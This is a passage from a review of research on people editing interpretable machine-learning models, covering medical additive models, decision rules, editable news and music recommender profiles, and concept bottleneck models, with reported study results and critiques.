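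For breathing rate, the physician chose the monotone operation over interpolation. Moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who probably do not need sepsis treatment, and a straight line would have erased the plateau that represented them. For blood pressure, the physician raised the risk at very low readings, although many of these were probably measurement errors. The physician also kept a sudden rise in risk at very high readings that was probably due to errors. In both cases a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case of sepsis. These decisions depend on medical values as well as medical facts, and Wang and colleagues note that the opposite choice could be right in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

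In the other trial, a machine-learning researcher edited the pneumonia model after discussion with a physician. The curve showed risk falling sharply after age 100, to the level of patients 30 years younger. The researcher raised that part of the curve to match slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 loaded patients and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, which accounts for the entire 0.0004 drop in accuracy. The researcher also smoothed a jump in risk between ages 86 and 87 and changed the contribution of asthma from −0.2 to zero. The −0.2 figure comes from the 2021 paper, which had described these edits as a hypothetical example.

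It can be unclear whether such an edit corrects an error, as with the jump at age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump might be an artefact, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, and proposed training on another sample to see whether it persisted. Smoothing the curve removes the jump even if it reflects a real difference in treatment.

For the user study, Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists through the InterpretML website. All seven built additive models at work, four of them in finance. Each spent about an hour editing a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans, guided by a list of suggested edits. On seven-point scales, they rated the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment.

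Several experts already changed their models at work by adding or removing features or adjusting the training settings. Two said they had to remove strange patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and some patterns make no sense as explanations. One said that smoothing curves and making them monotone had improved accuracy in use, but the study did not test this.

Participants disagreed about how to handle one curve, in which the model gave borrowers with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five participants found this plausible, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised these borrowers' score anyway, one because they wanted a relationship that ran in a single direction and the other because they did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the trend but smoothed out its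 bumps, and a fourth would have asked finance experts first. The participant who wanted a single direction also worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they liked.

In these trials, people were able to make the edits they intended, and seven volunteers who already used additive models enjoyed making them. The trials do not establish whether the edits helped anyone. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there, but neither paper reports results from patients treated with an edited model.

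### Why the old records cannot judge the correction

Comparing the original and edited models on held-out patients, the usual test, gives the wrong answer for the asthma term. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and doctors sent those with asthma to intensive care too, so the original model will predict their deaths well.

Take 1,000 patients with asthma and suppose that 10% die with intensive care and 17% die at home. The original model predicts 10% for each of them and the edited model predicts 17%. One common measure of error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and a survival as 0:

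| Patients | Deaths | Error of original model | Error of edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the old records, with intensive care | 100 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Sent home | 170 | 0.146 | 0.141 |

The edited model performs worse on the old records but is better for the decision the hospital has to make. Researchers have data only for the first row. To collect data for the second, they would have to withhold intensive care from patients who need it, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect unbiased data is usually unethical.

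A lower score on the old records does not show that an edit is right, either. If the physician had mistakenly set the asthma term to +3, the score would have dropped even further. The physician can trust the correction because of a fact from outside the model, that these patients had received intensive care. The 17% in the example is an assumption, and anyone editing a real model has to make a similar one.

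Held-out data can still help identify flaws caused by having too little training data. Few patients in the pneumonia data were over 95, so the drop in risk after age 100 may be due to chance. Records of other very old patients could show whether it is. In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues predicted that raising this part of the curve would make the model generalise better, but they did not test this on new patients. In the 2022 trials, the performance panel showed scores for 5,000 patients from the training data, on which almost any change to a fitted curve is likely to lower the score.

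Wang and colleagues call accuracy on training and test data "a secondary metric" for this reason, and argue that researchers need to measure how an edited model performs in its intended use. In a talk about medical models, Caruana (2017) took a stronger position. He said that a model with an AUC of 0.95 on test data from a million patients would not be safe to use until a human expert had understood and edited it.

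Another approach lets people choose only among models that fit the data about equally well. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023), the user asks for a shape and the program looks for the nearest curve within this set. One diabetes model had a jump in its blood-pressure curve at about 60. When a user asked for a curve that only falls, the program could find one that was just as accurate. If a request lay outside the set, the nearest curve might keep a small jump.

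Restricting edits to this set protects a model from careless changes and works well for flaws that can be fixed without contradicting the data. It would be a poor way to correct the asthma term, because intensive care lowered the death rate of asthma patients in the records. A large enough correction could fall outside the set, and the program would then return a curve that keeps some of the dangerous pattern.

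### Misreading the curves

Experts can correct only the flaws they notice. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could find flaws using InterpretML's displays of additive models. For comparison, other participants used SHAP, a post-hoc method that explains a prediction by dividing the credit for it among the features.

In the first study, 11 data scientists at a large technology company explored a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had put faults into the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless programmers sometimes do with missing values. This made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the others said that the plot clearly showed the effect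 of being 38 and that it made sense.

The study covered six common problems, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. They still rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those who saw the additive model answered factual questions about the displays more accurately than those who saw SHAP, and found the task less demanding. Across both groups, though, only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis on the graph of a single feature, and 47.6% did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Someone who does this could badly misjudge an edit, because a score of −0.6 is a change in log-odds, not a 60% drop in risk.

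The researchers showed some participants displays with shuffled feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less willing to put it into use and no more likely to voice suspicions about it. People with more machine-learning experience, and people who read the displays more accurately, rated the model as less ready for use.

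Kaur and colleagues did not ask participants to edit a model, and most of the 11 participants in the first study were unfamiliar with the income data. A physician has a better chance of noticing that a pneumonia model has the effect of asthma backwards. But a physician may know less about log-odds than the data scientists did, so finding and fixing a flaw may take knowledge of both the subject and the statistics.

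### Edits and audits since 2024

Researchers have since edited additive models outside medicine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a model that detects overshooting tops in satellite images. These are domes of cloud that rise above a thunderstorm where its updraught is strongest. Editing the model changes which combinations of measurements count as a detection. An edit can be limited to a small region of values, whereas changing the weight in a linear model affects the whole range.

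*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies the idea to lateral spreading, where an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways. After training, a two-stage procedure changes the curves of features whose physical effects engineers understand. The rest of the model needs no retraining.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) reported in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models could also describe additive models, answer questions about them and point out possible faults. Their program, TalkToEBM, passes the graphs of an explainable boosting machine to a language model. It could draw attention to a spike like the one at age 38, but its developers did not test whether the surprising patterns it found also appeared in new patients.

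In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models, including two explainable boosting machines, on data from a large stroke trial. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in every copy, so they knew what an audit should find. The flaw was either too little predicted risk for a group of patients, a reversed effect of a known risk factor, or a sudden step in a curve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each. It had no access to the curves and had to infer each model's behaviour by requesting predictions for patients it made up.

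GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. A program that the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found every planted flaw. The prompt also told the language model which kinds of problem to report, so the result does not show how well it would find a flaw that nobody had described.

It reported many other problems too. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real steps or dips that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. Audits of explainable boosting machines produced the longest lists, averaging 22.5 problems, because these models' curves consist of steps. An editor who smoothed out every problem on such a list would make many changes of little value.

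The researchers also asked for relationships that a doctor would not expect, and checked them on patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 such relationships in the eight clean models, 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Most of these relationships were therefore probably noise, and an editor might reasonably smooth them away. The check is less useful for flaws like the asthma term, because if doctors treated a group of patients differently throughout the trial, the resulting pattern would also hold in the later patients.

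## How do people edit decision rules and recommendation profiles?

People edit a decision rule by adding a condition, removing one or changing a threshold. They edit a recommendation profile by changing its list of interests. People can read both as statements, such as "refuse the loan if the applicant's debts are too high" or "this reader follows news about school safety", so editors do not need to understand log-odds, which confused many people who read the curves of additive models. Editors still cannot easily tell whether an edit will improve the model.

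### What an edit does to a rule

Suppose a bank uses this rule:

IF debts are above 40% of income THEN refuse, OTHERWISE approve

The rule *covers* an applicant when its condition is true. Adding a condition with AND makes it cover fewer applicants, and removing one makes it cover more. Raising the threshold from 40% to 50% also makes it cover fewer applicants, but changes the decision only for those between the two figures.

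Say the rule covers 100 past applicants, and refusal was right for 70 of them. An editor adds "AND the applicant missed a payment last year". The rule now covers 60 people and is right about 54. The other 40 fall to the default, approval, which is right for 24:

| | Rightly refused | Wrongly refused | Rightly approved | Wrongly approved | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
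| After the edit | 54 | 6 | 24 | 16 | 78 |

The rule's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the number of right decisions rises only from 70 to 78. The edit prevents 24 wrongful refusals and gives loans to 16 people who will not repay. An editor who looked only at the cases the rule still covers would miss these bad loans and overestimate the gain. The bank loses money on the edit if a bad loan costs more than 1.5 times as much as turning away a good customer.

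Many models combine their rules in a *decision tree*, a flowchart in which every case starts at the same question and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Changing the threshold in the first question sends some cases down a different branch, where other conditions apply. An edit near the top can therefore affect which cases reach a rule that the editor didn't change.

### How CoExplain shares the editing

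In *Editable XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a tool called CoExplain in which a person and a learning program edit the same decision tree. They first ran an elicitation study to find out what help people want. Fourteen people from a local university, aged 20 to 29, used a simple editor without automatic help to write rules predicting whether someone has a high income, whether a house is expensive and whether a patient has heart disease. For each task they saw a guideline rule as background knowledge and a running accuracy figure, and they explained their edits aloud.

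All 14 participants wrote rules for all three tasks. Most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning, although the guideline rules were more accurate. One participant said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. Many revised their rules over several rounds without reaching a satisfactory score, and a few then rebuilt them. Participants often asked for help with thresholds, and one wanted to know what a normal resting blood pressure is. They also wanted suggestions for reorganising a tree without changing the core of their work.

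CoExplain offers this help by keeping a decision tree and a small neural network consistent with each other. To explain the network to a person, it trains a tree to reproduce the network's predictions. This tree is a post-hoc explanation, but in the main experiment it agreed with the network on about 97% of cases.

To turn a person's tree into a network, CoExplain represents each condition by two artificial neurons, one active when the condition is true and the other when it is false. Later layers combine the conditions with arithmetic versions of AND and OR:

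p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

p OR q = min(1, p + q)

p and q are 1 for true and 0 for false. AND gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both are true and 0 if only one is. CoExplain replaces the abrupt switch from false to true with a smooth curve, so that training can shift a threshold gradually.

The user can then ask the program to improve the rules. In the cautious setting, training changes only the thresholds, and the user can lock any that should stay as they are. In the bolder setting, training can change the whole network, including spare neurons that may become new conditions. To stop the program from simply replacing the person's rules, the researchers added two penalties:

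total loss = error on the training data + λ₁ × (disagreement with the user's predictions) + λ₂ × (distance from the user's tree)

The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Users set the two λ values with sliders. They see the proposed tree beside their own and can accept all or part of it.

In one log, the participant's first income rules were right on 66.0% of the training data, and the program's version was right on 71.8%. The participant accepted that version and edited it further, which lowered accuracy to 68.6%. The program raised it to 71.9%, more edits lowered it to 71.8%, and a last round of training raised it to 73.8%.

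### What editing did to accuracy and understanding

The main experiment had 43 participants from a university, few of them experts in any of the three subjects. One group could only read the model's rules, another edited rules by hand, and the third used CoExplain. To make the participants' knowledge conflict with the model, the researchers split each dataset in two, by sex for income and heart disease and by building age for houses. They took the guideline rules that participants saw from one part, the guideline data, and trained the read-only model on the other, the original data.

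For 20 cases in each task, participants predicted what the model would decide, first without its rules in view and then with them:

| Average result | Reading only | Editing by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Model's decisions predicted with rules in view: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| The same: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| The same: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
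| Model's accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the model's tree from the guideline rule | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Both editing groups were much better at predicting their models, even before they looked at the rules. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the *generation effect*, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. But the experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. The editors were predicting models they had shaped to fit their beliefs, while the readers were predicting a model trained on data that conflicted with the guideline they had just learned. Another group, given someone else's edited rules that followed the guideline, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

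Whether editing made the models more accurate depended on the data they were tested on. On the original data, hand editing lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points compared with the read-only model, and CoExplain recovered about half of this loss. On the guideline data, the read-only model did no better than chance and the edited models did far better, although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This evidence suggests that editing is useful when a model was trained on one population but will be used on another that the person editing it knows something about. The researchers supplied that knowledge in this experiment, and a real expert's knowledge might fit the new population less well than a rule computed from its data.

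Participants who could edit also felt that they understood more. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated their understanding of the model's decisions at 1.69 when editing by hand, 1.36 when using CoExplain, and 0.31 when only reading. CoExplain's users accepted about 90% of its suggestions, some because they could not judge them. A pharmacy student accepted a new threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar, and another participant considered dropping age from the rules about houses after the program had repeatedly rejected it.

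The comparison between hand editing and CoExplain may not have been randomized. The paper reports random assignment, but the 14 hand editors appear to be the 14 people from the elicitation study, since they have the same participant codes. If so, they took part before the researchers had designed CoExplain and could not have been randomly assigned between the two tools.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much labelling would achieve the same result on heart disease. A simulated person who labelled cases according to the guideline rule needed 148 labels to match the average CoExplain user. At 6.6 seconds per label, this would take about 16 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing. The comparison is biased towards editing because CoExplain's users had seen the guideline rule and could copy from it. Someone whose knowledge came from experience with individual patients would first have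 to turn it into a rule.

### Striking words out of a news profile

A recommendation profile describes one person's interests, and the recommender uses it to rank new articles, songs or products. These profiles are often hidden from users. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) asked whether letting people see and edit their profiles helps or harms.

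The YourNews system gathered articles from 62 news feeds. For each news category, such as health, it built a profile of up to 100 weighted words from the articles a reader had opened. Words that were frequent in an article but rare elsewhere got the highest weights. The reader could strike out a word with one click, restore it, or add a new one, and the recommendations changed at once.

YourNews ranked articles by *cosine similarity*, which compares the profile's word weights p with an article's word weights a:

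similarity = (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) / (√(p₁² + p₂² + …) × √(a₁² + a₂² + …))

The result is 0 if the two have no words in common and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions. Suppose that a reader's profile gives "school" a weight of 3 and "shooting" a weight of 2, and that each word in the articles below has a weight of 1. The reader has seen enough stories about the same school shooting and strikes out "school" in the hope of something new:

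| Article | Words | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safety plan for schools | "school", "police" | 0.59 | 0 |
| Shooting outside a bar | "shooting", "police" | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The reader wanted fewer repeated stories. The edit instead removed every article that mentioned schools but not shootings, including those with new information, and moved a story about a bar to the top.

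Ten graduate students in information science tested YourNews by playing analysts who had to collect articles on two assigned subjects, school security and food contamination. Each student used a version with an editable profile for one subject and an otherwise identical version with a hidden profile for the other. They worked in two sessions, which simulated news from two dates nine days apart. Three annotators judged the relevance of 456 articles, so the scores did not depend on the students' opinions.

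In the second session, over 90% of the articles that the hidden profile ranked highest were relevant. With the editable profile, an average of about 71% of the top 20 were relevant, calculated from the individual results. Of the articles the students chose, 75% were relevant with the editable profile, compared with 87% with the hidden one. The collections they made with the editable profile also covered fewer of the main events, 60% compared with 75% for food contamination and 71% compared with 78% for school security.

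The student who made the most edits, removing 15 words and adding one, had the worst recommendations. Only 30% of this student's top 20 articles were relevant, compared with 94% and 100% for two others who worked on the same subject and didn't edit their profiles. This pattern alone does not show that the edits did the damage, because people with poor recommendations have more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random, although there were only ten participants. Ahn and colleagues also estimated that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one, but this figure is very rough because it comes from the weighting that best fitted five people's results on each subject.

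The students nevertheless rated their experience with the editable version slightly higher, at 3.9 out of 5 against 3.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper labels 1 as the most favourable answer but treats high scores as favourable.) Their enthusiasm for adding words fell from 4.1 in the first session to 2.9 in the second. Many said that the edits had less effect than they expected and the system kept showing them articles they already knew.

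Ahn and colleagues had expected immediate updates to prevent the harm. In a 2004 study by Waern, people edited news profiles without seeing the results until later. Their edits improved poor profiles but usually damaged good ones, and they could not tell a good profile from a bad one. The YourNews students could watch the list change, but they may have been no better at telling whether it had improved. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) tested another news system with an editable profile and also advised caution.

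### Moving sliders in a music recommender

*TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) reported a better result with a music recommender. The recommender started from the bands a person had "liked" on Facebook and looked for connections to other bands through Wikipedia articles, the person's Facebook friends and Twitter users who were knowledgeable about music. Three columns showed the liked bands, the connections and the recommendations, with lines between related items.

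Users could adjust the weight of nearly everything with a slider. Raising the slider for Pink Floyd increased the weight of Wikipedia's category for English rock groups, which moved the Beatles and Radiohead up the list. Users could also turn a whole source up or down, for example to rely more on friends than on Wikipedia. The standard version scored each band by adding up the weights of everything connected to it and multiplying the sum by the number of sources that had suggested it.

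The 32 participants, mostly students, adjusted the sliders in three versions of the system. One showed only their own bands, another added the connections, and the full version also showed the recommendations changing as they worked. Participants then saw the top 15 recommendations from each version and from six automatic methods, in random order, and rated each recommendation from one to five stars. The researchers converted these ratings into a utility score that ignores ratings of two stars or fewer and gives more weight to bands near the top of a list.

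The full interactive version scored 7.54 on average, and the best automatic method scored about 6.0. The three automatic methods that used a single source scored between 3.5 and 4.4. These scores are best read as a ranking, because the formula and settings printed in the paper allow a maximum of only 4. The main statistical test also seems to have used complete data from about 15 of the 32 participants, judging by its reported figures.

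Bostandjiev and colleagues themselves write that the comparison the full version won was not fair. People who used that version could see its recommendations while they moved the sliders, so they could keep adjusting until the list contained bands they liked, and then they rated those same bands. Their ratings measure how well people can arrange a list in front of them, not whether the adjusted profile would predict their opinion of bands they had not yet seen.

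A larger experiment removed this advantage by showing participants the recommendations only after they had finished with the sliders. In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) gave a modified TasteWeights to 267 adult Facebook users in the United States. Some adjusted the weights of their bands, some adjusted those of their friends, and the rest adjusted nothing.

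People with sliders found the system easier to understand. This made them feel more in control, which was associated with a better opinion of the recommendations and greater satisfaction. Average star ratings for individual bands hardly differed, at 3.27 without sliders, 3.15 with sliders for bands and 3.38 with sliders for friends. Only the small difference between the two kinds of slider was clearly more than chance. When people could not use the results to guide their adjustments, control improved their opinion of the system much more than it improved the recommendations.

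### Why the news edits failed and the music edits worked

Both YourNews and the full version of TasteWeights had live updates, so these cannot be the whole explanation. They helped only where people could recognise an improvement. Listeners can tell at a glance whether a list contains more bands they like, but the YourNews students were working on subjects someone else had chosen and had to guess which unread articles would be relevant.

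The two studies also differed in who judged the recommendations. The person who moved the sliders judged them in TasteWeights, while YourNews used annotators, who marked an article as relevant whether or not the student had already read it. Some of the edits that lowered the score may have been attempts to remove repeated stories, and those edits would count as failures even if they worked. They do not seem to have worked well, however, since the students also covered fewer events in their collections.

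The starting profiles differed as well. A Facebook "like" does not record how much someone likes a band, so TasteWeights began by giving every band the same weight of 0.5. The sliders gave it information it could not get any other way. YourNews had already learned its weights from what the students read, and over 90% of its top recommendations were relevant when the profile was hidden. Edits could therefore improve the recommendations only slightly but could make them much worse, which fits Waern's finding about good and poor profiles.

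A slider allows small adjustments, whereas striking out a word removes its whole contribution to every article. People can easily judge what they think of Pink Floyd, but it is much harder for them to foresee how the word "school" affects a ranking of hundreds of articles.

### Profiles and rules in plain language

Newer recommenders describe a person's interests in phrases or sentences, which are easier to judge than single words. In 2023, Sheshera Mysore and colleagues introduced LACE, which recommends texts such as research papers. It describes each user with a short list of readable concepts drawn from documents the user has read, and learns from those documents what each concept means for that user. The user can edit the list to change the recommendations. The researchers tested this with simulated users and then with real ones, who improved their recommendations by editing their profiles.

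TEARS, a recommender published in 2025, uses a language model to write a plain-prose summary of a person's tastes, which the person can edit. It combines this summary with a conventional model trained on people's past choices. Its developers used simulated users to measure how well edits to the summary steered the recommendations. Those tests don't show whether real people would make a good profile worse by editing it, as the YourNews students did.

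Edits to a prose profile also have less certain effects than direct edits. When a YourNews reader struck out a word, the program stopped using it. But if someone adds "fewer war films, unless they are old" to a summary, a language model has to interpret the sentence, and that person can find out how it did so only by looking at the new recommendations.

Language models can also help to edit rules. Chen and colleagues gave one a set of income rules and asked it to improve their accuracy with as few changes as possible. It lowered some thresholds, raised others, such as one for age from 30 to 32, and added an age condition to another branch. CoExplain could then train the edited rules further. This was a demonstration without participants. In the printed answer, the same feature is called "working-hours" in some conditions and "hours-per-week" in another, which someone would have to correct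 before the rules could run.

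## What does correcting a model's intermediate concepts achieve?

Correcting a model's intermediate concepts can fix its prediction for the case at hand. Accuracy improves greatly in simulations of such corrections, but much less when real people make them, partly because they leave most of the wrong concepts unchanged. Word weights and rules are a poor fit for inputs that mean nothing to a person by themselves, such as the pixels of an x-ray. For these inputs, researchers have the model first predict properties that people can name, such as "bone spur", and then work out its answer from those.

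### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models with two parts. The first part, g, turns the input x into a score for each *concept*, a property that people have named in advance. The second part, f, turns those scores into the answer:

prediction = f(g(x))

The concepts form a bottleneck because they are f's only input. In these experiments g was a large, opaque neural network, while f was much smaller and for one task was a weighted sum. A person can therefore see that the model scored a knee joint as narrow, but not how it got that score from the pixels. Training such a model requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer.

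Suppose that a model predicts severe arthritis from two concepts, a narrow joint space (a) and a bone spur (b), each scored from 0 to 1:

score = −1 + 2a + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For one x-ray, g gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.6. The score is −1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = −0.2, so the probability of severe arthritis is 45%. A radiologist sees in the image that the joint space is clearly narrow and changes a to 1. The score rises to 1.6 and the probability to 83%.

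This *test-time correction* affects only one patient. The network that missed the narrow joint is unchanged and may miss the next one too. To change the model itself, the radiologist would have to edit the weights in f, for example by replacing the 2 with 0. The table adds a second patient, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2:

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 73% |
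| After correcting a to 1 for the first patient | 83% | 73% |
| After setting the weight on a to zero | 40% | 31% |

Correcting a concept is the right repair when the model has misread one image. If the model draws the wrong conclusion from a concept, it is better to edit a weight, as a physician might delete the asthma term from an additive model.

### Pruning concepts from the model

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the lasting kind of edit. They converted ordinary image classifiers into models that answer from concept scores. For each concept, they found a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated images with the concept from images without it, or took the direction from a model that links images to text. They then trained a new weighted sum of the concept scores to predict the answers. The conversion reduced accuracy only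 a little on some tasks but a lot on others. On a task with 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%.

The user study had nine scenarios with a spurious concept. In one, every training image of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test images of keyboards had no cats. The study deliberately recruited mostly machine-learning practitioners and researchers as its thirty volunteers. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to *prune*. The program then set the weights of those concepts to zero. The volunteers did not see the model's accuracy until they had finished. On average, they pruned 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds per scenario.

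| Treatment of the model | Average accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.620 |
| Pruning the same number of concepts at random | 0.604 |
| Pruning by the volunteers | 0.719 |
| Pruning whichever concepts helped most on test images | 0.740 |
| Further training on images like the test images | 0.824 |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across the scenarios, but only eight improved it in every scenario. The last two treatments used information that the volunteers did not have. Without any new images, the volunteers got almost half the benefit of further training, using only the common-sense knowledge that a cat is not part of a keyboard. The table does not show how pruning affected the other classes.

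In 2024, however, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, could not reproduce the benefit of editing. In their user study, pruning lowered accuracy from 0.822 to 0.733. Random pruning gave 0.741, and even the program that chose the best concepts to prune reached only 0.747, so poor judgement by the users cannot explain the loss. When the researchers themselves pruned the concept they knew to be spurious, accuracy hardly changed, from 0.8637 to 0.8639. Their unedited models were much more accurate than those in the original study and may have depended less on the spurious concepts, leaving little to repair. They did reproduce the other main claims about converting models. The evidence on pruning by hand therefore consists of one positive study and one failed reproduction.

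### Corrections from an answer key

Koh and colleagues tested corrections to single cases using a program instead of human participants. The program looked up the true value of a concept, substituted it for the model's score and recorded the new prediction. The tests used 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

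The model graded arthritis in the x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two concepts reduced its typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist, so the researchers thought that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could establish this.

On the birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues called these results optimistic. They had cleaned up the concept labels by giving every bird the majority value for its species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled black-winged. A "correction" therefore gave the model the typical value for the right species, which partly revealed the answer. The program corrected only concepts about parts of the bird visible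 in the photograph, but it made no mistakes, whereas a person might.

Researchers still describe tests of this kind as human intervention. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the 20 classes that its models most often got wrong. The bottleneck in these models is a written caption, and a program added the top-ranked concept for the image's true class to each caption. A person would already need to know the true class to choose that concept. The test shows that the classifier responds to an added concept, but it gives little evidence of how much a person unsure of the answer would help.

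### Corrections from people

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (December 2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues had people correct the model's concepts instead of taking the corrections from ground-truth labels. In two experiments, participants made decisions with a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion.

In the first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten images as showing either a malignant melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified seven of the ten images correctly. Every participant could change the concept scores with sliders and see the model's answer update. Half also had *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a concept's score.

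The doctors were right on 78.3% of the images. Those who changed concepts scored 78.6% and those who didn't scored 78.0%. Saliency maps were associated with higher accuracy (81.7% against 75.0%), but with six people in each group this could easily be chance. Nobody diagnosed the images without the model, so we can't tell from this study whether the model helped.

The second experiment had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of the card game Blackjack. The model looked at the cards, predicted concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and suggested a move. Participants played the first game alone and the other 14 with the model. One version of the model chose the right move for 98.9% of test hands. The researchers had weakened the other by training it on cards with a different design for aces and sevens, and it was right for 81.3%. The table gives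 the share of moves that matched a standard strategy guide:

| What participants had | Accurate model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: did not use the sliders | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same with saliency maps: did not use the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
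| The same with saliency maps: used them | 83.4% | 86.6% |

People played better when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the suggested move (one-sided p = 0.042). Changing the concepts had no statistically significant effect. When the model was weak, people who used the sliders to change the concepts did better than those who didn't. But only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, and because they chose to, the sliders may not have caused the difference. Even the best group would probably have played better by copying the accurate model every time.

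Nearly half of the doctors' slider changes (45 of 93) and about two-thirds of the players' (160 of 243) were adjustments rather than error corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the participant moved a concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. They classed all other changes as adjustments, including moving a slider back and forth to see what would happen. Simulations take their corrections from an answer key, so they leave out this kind of exploration. The participants' changes usually made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's answers mostly stayed as accurate as before or got worse. Only the weakened Blackjack model improved in some cases.

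Participants made fewer changes over time, which fits the idea that they were exploring. Doctors with saliency maps soon made almost no changes, while those without them made fewer at first and then more again on later images. Blackjack players made fewer and fewer changes to concepts the model had right, apart from a burst by one group in game 13. When the model had concepts wrong, they kept making about two changes per hand. Furby and colleagues conclude that people first learn how the model responds and then save their effort for its mistakes, though they accept that some of the decline may be due to fading novelty.

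Players were also more likely to choose a move that the model had suggested when they had used the sliders to change a concept (86.7% of the time) than when they had not (77.1%). Since their accuracy did not clearly rise, the researchers warn that the sliders may lead people to rely on a model too much.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticised these experiments for their small groups, their lack of a proper comparison with unaided people, and their use of sliders for concepts that are either true or false. They ran two larger experiments, with 705 participants in total after exclusions. In one, people decided whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, eight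 of which the model classified correctly. Each model used only six concepts, which participants could switch on or off.

| Support (assigned at random) | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people did better with editable concepts than with no support, but not clearly better than with the model's answer alone. They did about as well with concepts they could see but not edit. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw these uneditable concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. Seeing the concepts may be enough to help people catch some of the model's mistakes.

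The experiments also help explain why people's corrections are less effective than those from an answer key, which fixes every concept it is asked about. Participants who could edit concepts changed only 22% of the wrong concepts in the emails and 33% of those in the sparrow photographs. They also changed 9% and 5% of the right ones, respectively. More than a third of these participants never changed anything.

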